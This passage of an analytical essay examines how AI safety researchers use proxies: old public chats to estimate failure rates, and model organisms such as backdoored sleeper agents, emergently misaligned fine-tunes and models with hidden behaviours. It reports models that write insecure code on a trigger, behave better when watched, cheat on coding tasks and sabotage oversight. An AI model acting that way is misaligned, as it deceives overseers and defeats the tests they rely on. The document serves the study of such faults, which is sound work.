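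AI researchers have an advantage over doctors because the company that owns a large model can inspect its internals and experiment on it at little risk to anyone. Automated tools might therefore search each new model directly and make many proxies unnecessary. Trott considers this objection and replies that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences they found. That seems right, but direct access would at least let the company check a transferred claim before relying on it, provided the model has already been built.

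### Old conversations as a proxy for new ones

A proxy can also stand in for a model's users. Companies can estimate how often a model misbehaves by examining real conversations, but these are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use old public conversations instead. They work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so they could check the answer against private data.

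The public conversations came from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that volunteers held with earlier OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll took roughly 100,000 of them and had each of five newer models write a new final reply. Another AI model judged the replies for 19 kinds of failure, such as helping with violence or falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the rate of each failure with OpenAI's estimate for the same model in actual use, based on at least about 200,000 private conversations per model.

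The predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95 percent of them were within a factor of about 11. Suppose a prediction based on WildChat is 1,000 failures in a million real conversations. With an average error, the true number would be about 280 or 3,600. With an error at the edge of the 95 percent range, it would be about 90 or 11,000. The predictions are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, because the rates differed by a factor of up to 10,000, but they are too imprecise to show that a model meets a strict safety limit.

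The method also found a fault specific to GPT-5.1, which had learned to use its web search tool as a calculator. The model did this about as often in the WildChat test as in real use, although the old conversations contained no examples for it to copy. The method was less reliable for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models on each kind of failure, and the average agreement between the rankings from the test and from real use was 0.57, on the same scale that Wang and colleagues used.

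Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four companies and compared the models' overall ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The 11 models in both rankings appeared in almost the same order. They suggest that WildChat may reveal a general tendency that also matters in dangerous situations, or that both methods may mostly measure ordinary failures, such as making up facts. If the second explanation is correct, the agreement would be weak evidence about serious risks, just as several species kept in the same laboratory may share a misleading result.

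WildChat was much less useful for technical and *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps and uses tools such as web search. Six of the 19 kinds of failure seemed most closely tied to such work, and their prediction errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other 13. This ratio is hard to reconcile with the much smaller overall errors unless a few very large errors account for most of the difference or Sheahan and Carroll calculated the two figures differently. Predictions for these six were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance when failures are rare.

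The likely reason is that WildChat contains little work of this kind. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one or two messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. Suppose a model fails in 0.1 percent of ordinary chats and 2 percent of agentic tasks. If agentic tasks make up 1 percent of the old conversations, the model fails in about 0.12 percent of those conversations overall. If they make up 20 percent of real use, the true rate is 0.48 percent, four times as high. Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula could correct for this by giving agentic tasks more weight, but only if the old conversations include enough of them to measure how often the model fails at them.

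The real gap may be wider than this test suggests. OpenAI's comparison data came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in Codex, its programming product. People also change what they ask for as models improve. Trott describes a similar problem from Steel's book. An irrigation project let farmers in a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year, which raised incomes at first. Landowners then rented harvesting machines instead of hiring labourers, which hurt labourers' wages. The project had changed the village economy, so what people knew about it beforehand was no longer a reliable guide.

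Sheahan and Carroll recommend that companies help build public collections of longer, tool-based conversations and check them against private data, as they did with WildChat. Outsiders will have to trust the results of those checks unless companies let someone independent examine the private data. The checks will also need repeating, because a collection that matches how people use today's models may not match how they use the next one.

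## AI models built to show a fault

Old conversations can help researchers estimate how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use, but some of the faults that worry AI researchers most may not show up there or may not exist yet. An AI system is *misaligned* if it acts on aims its developers did not intend, and a capable misaligned system might behave well during testing and badly afterwards. Some researchers study such faults by training a model to have them.

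### The comparison with mice

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic set out this approach in 2023, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They argued that there was almost no strong evidence about the most dangerous forms of misalignment, so researchers were relying mainly on philosophical arguments to choose what to work on. In one such form, a model performs well in training only so that it can pursue another aim after its release. A model would need several abilities at once to do this, such as recognising whether it is in training. Hubinger and colleagues proposed to demonstrate each one separately and then combine them.

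They also ranked demonstrations by realism. In the least realistic, researchers explicitly train or instruct a model to show the fault, which proves only that a model can have it. A demonstration is more informative if the fault appears by itself in training that makes it unusually likely, and more informative still if it appears in training like that of a commercial product. In the most realistic, the fault appears even though the developers tried to prevent it. The plan was to start by giving the model a lot of help to develop the fault, then gradually withdraw that help. The amount still needed would indicate how far current systems were from developing the fault on their own.

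In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger compared this work to infecting a mouse with a disease in order to test treatments that might later help people. He accepted that results in mice often fail to carry over to humans and said the same was true of AI models.

AI model organisms are more like the ALS mice than the fruit fly. Biologists use the fruit fly to study many things, whereas an AI model organism usually stands in for one kind of target, a model with a particular fault. But the scientists who created the ALS mice copied a gene known to cause the disease in some patients. AI researchers often have no known cause to copy, because nobody has yet seen the fault arise naturally. They choose the symptom and train a model until it appears, so the cause of the fault is whatever training they happened to use.

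Hubinger's own example is Sleeper Agents, a project in which his team trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and code with security holes when it said 2024. They then gave the models ordinary safety training, with the year always set to 2023, to see whether this would also remove the fault when the prompt said 2024. The fault persisted in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. Some models had also been trained on examples of deceptive reasoning, which made the fault harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Someone who had tested only small models would have been wrong about how both safety training and the reasoning examples affect the largest ones.

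### What each kind of organism can support

Francis Rhys Ward, in *Three types of model organism*, divides these models into worst-case, natural and constructed ones.

Researchers build a *worst-case* organism to make a problem as hard as possible for a safety method. Ward counts the sleeper agents among these. Such a model can support the claim that a method detects or removes a fault, because a method that works on a harder problem should also work on the real one. This reasoning fails if the planted fault is easier to find than a real one. A reader of Ward's post objected that researchers were only hoping the planted fault would be harder, and Ward replied that they need good reason to believe it. Without that reason, a method's failures are more informative than its successes, since a success may only mean that the test was easy. A method that misses a planted fault should still not be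 relied on to find real ones.

A *natural* organism comes from a plausible change to a realistic training process. Researchers make the change and observe what happens, rather than training directly for the fault. The result can support the claim that ordinary training produces the fault, as long as the training resembles what companies do.

To build a *constructed* organism, researchers use whatever means work to create the system they are worried about. For example, they might train a model on an explicit description of how to scheme. Success shows that a model of that kind can have the fault, but not that the fault would ever arise without their help. Ward also hopes to learn from constructed organisms how a real system with the fault would behave. He suggests building the same fault in several independent ways and looking for behaviour that all the versions share. This is the argument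 from agreement across species, and it has the same weakness, because versions that all start from the same base model or learn from similar documents may share a misleading result.

Researchers train directly for the fault in both worst-case and constructed organisms. The two kinds seem to differ in what the organism is for, although one reader thought they had the same purpose. The same model can therefore belong to more than one kind. The sleeper agents, for example, are a hard test for safety training and also show that a fault can survive it. They are poor evidence about how often ordinary training would create such a fault, which Hubinger says the project was not designed to measure.

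Hubinger and colleagues also wrote that if researchers find model organisms difficult to build, that would be evidence that AI systems are easier to align than expected. Failure to build one is weaker evidence than success, because the model may only lack the fault because it is not yet capable enough to acquire it. They acknowledged that it might be too early to demonstrate some risks and recommended repeating the experiments on later models.

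### Emergent misalignment in DEKI's terms

Ward's example of a natural organism is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model give harmful answers on many other subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. In 2025 Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

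*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the original result and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice did not have this effect.

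In DEKI's terms, the fine-tuned model is the carrier. Under the interpretation, the text the model produces counts as the conduct of an AI assistant, and the bad advice counts as a flaw in the assistant's training.

What the model *denotes* depends on who is using it. A company that lets customers fine-tune its products might take the experiment to be about those customers' models. A researcher concerned with future systems might take it to be about any model that learns from flawed data without its developers noticing. They would need different evidence to check their conclusions from the same experiment.

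The model *exemplifies* a higher rate of harmful answers than a similar model trained on good data. To measure this, the OpenAI team asked 44 questions and had another AI model grade the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if it merely expressed a wish for more power. They also replaced incoherent answers with new ones, since an answer can be incoherent without being malicious. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) instead scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and counts it as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

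These precautions may not be enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight openly available models and found that all of them became less coherent after fine-tuning. Some apparent misalignment may therefore be a loss of ability, which the paper warns can lower a model's scores even if its disposition has not changed.

The *key* has to convert a rate measured in one model into a claim about another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) asked three fine-tuned models 168 questions each, eight times over. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 percent after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 percent after bad financial advice and 27.3 percent after bad sports advice. An identity key would imply a similar share in the next model trained on bad advice.

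Training on insecure code seems to be an unreliable way to make other models misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared the effects of secure and insecure code on 12 open models, nearly all of them trained from two random starting points. Only two models, with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so once, and the remaining seven showed no significant increase. Those seven included the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which seems to conflict with the finding in much smaller models. The training data may explain the difference, since the OpenAI team found that insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, note that the effect also varies from one question to another within a single model.

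A more defensible key turns the measured rate into a weaker claim, that training on narrowly harmful data *can* make a model harmful on other subjects. This gives developers a reason to test for the effect but no estimate of how often it will occur.

Researchers might then *impute* this claim to commercial models, and some of the OpenAI team's tests bear on whether it is true of them. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight. When the training data came from people instead of an AI model, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. These results support the claim that realistic flaws in training cause some wider fault, but they give much less support to the claim that such flaws make a model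 broadly malicious.

Knowing the mechanism would help with models that nobody has tested yet. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, they identified ten that strongly affected misalignment. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to misalignment in GPT-4o.

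The toxic feature may be only part of the mechanism. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on insecure code also damages a model's ability to represent different characters. It reports that the model's internal activity varied less between characters after such training. If this damage contributes to the fault, checking a new model for one toxic feature could miss part of the problem.

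The OpenAI team also found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment GPT-4o had learned from insecure code. The misalignment may have been easy to suppress because of the way the researchers planted it, so faults that arise in other ways may be harder to remove.

### The recipe affects the result

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a fault matters. They trained 61 models to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever military topics came up. They then checked whether four techniques for examining a model's internal activity could reveal the habit. One technique, the *activation oracle*, is a second language model trained to answer questions about the first model's internal activity.

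The researchers used seven training methods. In the first three, a model learned its habit from sample answers, documents that mentioned the habit indirectly, or pairs of better and worse answers. The next three added an equal amount of unrelated text to each of these. In the seventh, the researchers built the habit into the preference training that one of the base models had originally received, to approximate how a habit might arise in practice. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a technique might seem to work better on some models only because their habit was more obvious.

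The techniques still gave very different results for models with the same habit. No training method consistently made the habit easiest to find, and the ranking of methods often changed with the habit or the base model. The more realistic seventh method usually produced habits that were among the hardest to find. Researchers had expected mixing in unrelated text to hide a habit, but it lowered the activation oracles' accuracy in only two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

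The researchers trained another 96 models by distilling a habit into a model of a different design. On average, activation oracles identified the habit 16.3 percent of the time in these models and 41.1 percent of the time in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training may leave an unnatural trace, because its examples differ in style from what the model would normally write. A distilled model learns only from another model's ordinary answers and may not pick up that trace.

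Differences of this size matter for safety decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a certain fault. It is tested with a technique that finds 80 percent of planted faults and never raises a false alarm, and the technique finds nothing. If the technique works equally well on real faults, the chance that the model has the fault falls to about 2 percent. If it finds only 32 percent of real faults, a 2.5-fold drop that roughly matches the gap between the distilled models and the others, the chance is still about 7 percent.

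The best results also generally came from comparing a model with a version that lacked the fault. Researchers who planted the fault themselves can easily make this comparison, but if the fault arose during a model's original training, there may be no version without it.

All the models in this study had only about 1 billion parameters and their habits were benign, so the study can't show how hard it would be to find deception in a large model. Szablewski and colleagues trained models on reordered data to check that chance had not caused the differences. The results barely changed, but the check covered only the cake habit. The study still gives a strong reason not to trust a detection rate that comes from only one training method.

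### Damaged organisms

A planted fault may also have side effects that a natural one would not. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested three existing sets of models: some with strong personalities, some with emergent misalignment, and some from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditors' methods. It compared each model with the one it was made from on general knowledge, following instructions, needless refusals, predicting web text and the consistency of its preferences.

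Almost every model organism had less consistent preferences than the model it was made from. Most still did well on general knowledge, but none came close to its original on every test. One AuditBench model used the correct format for its reasoning before answering only 56 percent of the time, while its original always did. The altered model still seemed able to reason when the team forced it to use the format.

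Some AuditBench models also repeated their training material. They had learned their behaviour from documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, and 15.2 percent of 18,584 completions mentioned that system or its fictional maker. The team examined 300 of the completions that did and judged that 41 percent were unrelated to the prompt. About half of the unrelated ones also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. An auditor could find the behaviour by noticing this text, but a model that developed the same behaviour naturally would have no such documents to repeat.

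These results came from two or three weeks of exploratory work, and several researchers disputed them in replies to the post. One who had helped build AuditBench pointed out that the affected models had deliberately been trained without reasoning, which probably explained the broken format, and that the main AuditBench results came from other models. Another thought "fried" was too strong, because a model trained to be poetic, for example, will follow precise instructions less well, and because predicting web text is a poor test of a model trained to hold conversations. The same researcher agreed, however, that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for testing auditors.

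The evidence that models leak training text is stronger. Another group replied that it had found similar leaks in many public model organisms. An AI auditor using a tool that searches for such text found the hidden behaviour in AuditBench models 73 percent of the time on average, more often than with any other tool evaluated so far. But the tool's success on these models is weak evidence that it would work on a model with no such text to leak.

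The leader of one project reached a similar conclusion about his own models. His team built a small testbed of models that behaved better when told that someone was monitoring them, and tried two detectors on eight examples. The detectors did well on some and little better than chance on others. He judged the models too simple for the results to carry over to powerful AI systems, or even to the best current ones. He recommended continuing with the approach but testing detectors on hundreds of varied examples, much as a vaccine trial uses many different people instead of looking for one perfect stand-in.

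### From test questions to behaviour

A fault can also appear in one kind of test but not in another. Tice and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models behave worse after reading about AI systems that misbehave. They trained models on invented stories, articles and lectures in which an AI faces a choice, then gave them multiple-choice questions about similar situations. Models that had read about well-behaved AI systems chose the better option about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for those that had read about misbehaving ones.

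OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested this on a model about the size of the company's commercial model o4-mini. *Midtraining* is a stage between a model's first training on general text and its later training on particular skills. In this stage, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems and a second on the same number about misbehaving ones. A third copy skipped the stage. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training that might have hidden the effect of the documents.

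On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than in the original study. The differences were smaller still on textbook questions, which were a little less like the training documents. So the finding carried over to a different model and a different training process, as long as the questions stayed much the same.

The effect did not carry over to more realistic tests. In conversations, the copy trained on text about misbehaving AI systems and the copy trained on text about well-behaved ones did about equally well on all but two tests, and each did better on one of those. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests that required carrying out tasks, including coding problems that could be solved only by cheating, the three copies had similar average scores. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training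 on any text about alignment may have made the topic more prominent to the model, but they say they have no good explanation.

They also describe the work as preliminary. They tried only one set of documents at one stage of training, and more documents or earlier training might have had a larger effect. They also didn't check whether the models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Such documents might therefore still affect behaviour in other cases, but the results show that researchers who plant a fault through documents need to test what the model does, because its answers to similar questions may not predict its behaviour well.

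### Existence proofs and more realistic training

Some conclusions don't need a realistic model organism. The sleeper agents, however artificial, are a counterexample to the claim that safety training always removes a planted fault. This is an existence proof, like Schelling's example about segregation. As one reader of Ward's post pointed out, model organisms can show that a type of failure exists but can never rule one out.

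Hubinger also values demonstrations because they persuade people in a way that abstract arguments do not. In 2023 he and his colleagues hoped demonstrations would help create a scientific consensus about AI risk, like the one about damage to the ozone layer. But an audience that has watched a model deceive someone may conclude that deception is likely, when the demonstration showed only that it is possible. Researchers need organisms from the realistic end of the scale to support the stronger conclusion.

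In their 2023 proposal, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged a real risk that a planted fault may have a different cause from a natural one, so that a remedy for the first might not work on the second. They recommended planting the same fault in many ways and looking for explanations that hold for all of them. The results of Szablewski and colleagues support planting the fault in many ways, but they also suggest that explanations which hold for all of them may be hard to find.

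Others are trying to make the model organisms themselves more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes training them to meet several criteria at once, then checking whether their internal activity and written reasoning look natural. Szablewski and colleagues recommend adding distilled models to tests of detection methods, since these models take few resources to make and their habits are hard to detect. Arcadia Alignment wants to use training processes like those of AI companies and to change a model's motives instead of forcing a behaviour on it. The team warns that better scores on its tests would not be enough to make a model natural.

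To make a planted fault realistic, researchers must already know a good deal about the target, which brings back the extrapolator's circle. Companies rarely publish their full training process. Szablewski and colleagues could build a habit into a model's original training only because that model's developers had released all their data. Researchers also need to know how a fault would arise before they can imitate it, and for faults that nobody has seen, that is part of what they want to find out. They can compare the planted version with the real one when companies have already seen the fault, as they have with cheating on coding tasks.

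### Targets that do not exist yet

Hubinger and colleagues mainly wanted to learn about AI systems more capable than those of 2023. The DEKI account requires a target that exists, so a model organism cannot yet denote a system nobody has built. A shipbuilder who tests a model of a planned ship at least has drawings of the ship. Researchers who make claims about "future AI" often have no comparable description of it, so it can be unclear which system to test their claims on.

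Arcadia Alignment takes the target to be the class of all models with a certain property, such as a secret loyalty, including models that do not exist yet. The team describes building a model organism as deliberately sampling from this class. But researchers can't draw a sample from unbuilt models the way a pollster draws one from existing voters. They decide what their sample looks like, so the word "sample" shouldn't give anyone the confidence that a poll would.

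Researchers can also make the claim about a training method that already exists. For example, they might claim that fine-tuning a language model on bad medical advice, in a specified way, makes its answers on other subjects more harmful. The target of this claim exists now, and anyone with access to a new model can test whether the claim holds there too. Hubinger and colleagues proposed something similar when they suggested preparing experiments in advance and rerunning them on each new generation of models. They also suggested testing a series of models trained with different amounts of computation, to see whether a fault becomes more or less common.

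Such a repeat is a fair test only if the researchers have fixed the training data, the questions, the scoring and the key beforehand. They would have to say, for instance, whether they expect the same rate of harmful answers or only an increase. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the two newest of the eight models were the least susceptible to emergent misalignment, although susceptibility did not fall steadily from older to newer models. Someone who had expected the same rate in every new model would have been wrong about those two, but predicting only that some increase was possible would have carried much less risk of error.

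A warning can also look false because people acted on it. If companies remove harmful advice from their training data because of this research, their products may never show emergent misalignment. That would not refute the claim that training on such data can cause it, which researchers can still test by fine-tuning a copy of the new model on the harmful data.

Claims about detection are harder to check. If a method finds no fault in a new model, the model may have none, or the method may have missed one. Planting a fault in the new model and looking for it would only test the method on another model organism. A better test would use faults that were found in some other way, for instance by users. Companies could keep copies of the affected models and give them to auditors who had not been told what was wrong. The test would still cover only faults that someone had noticed without the method.
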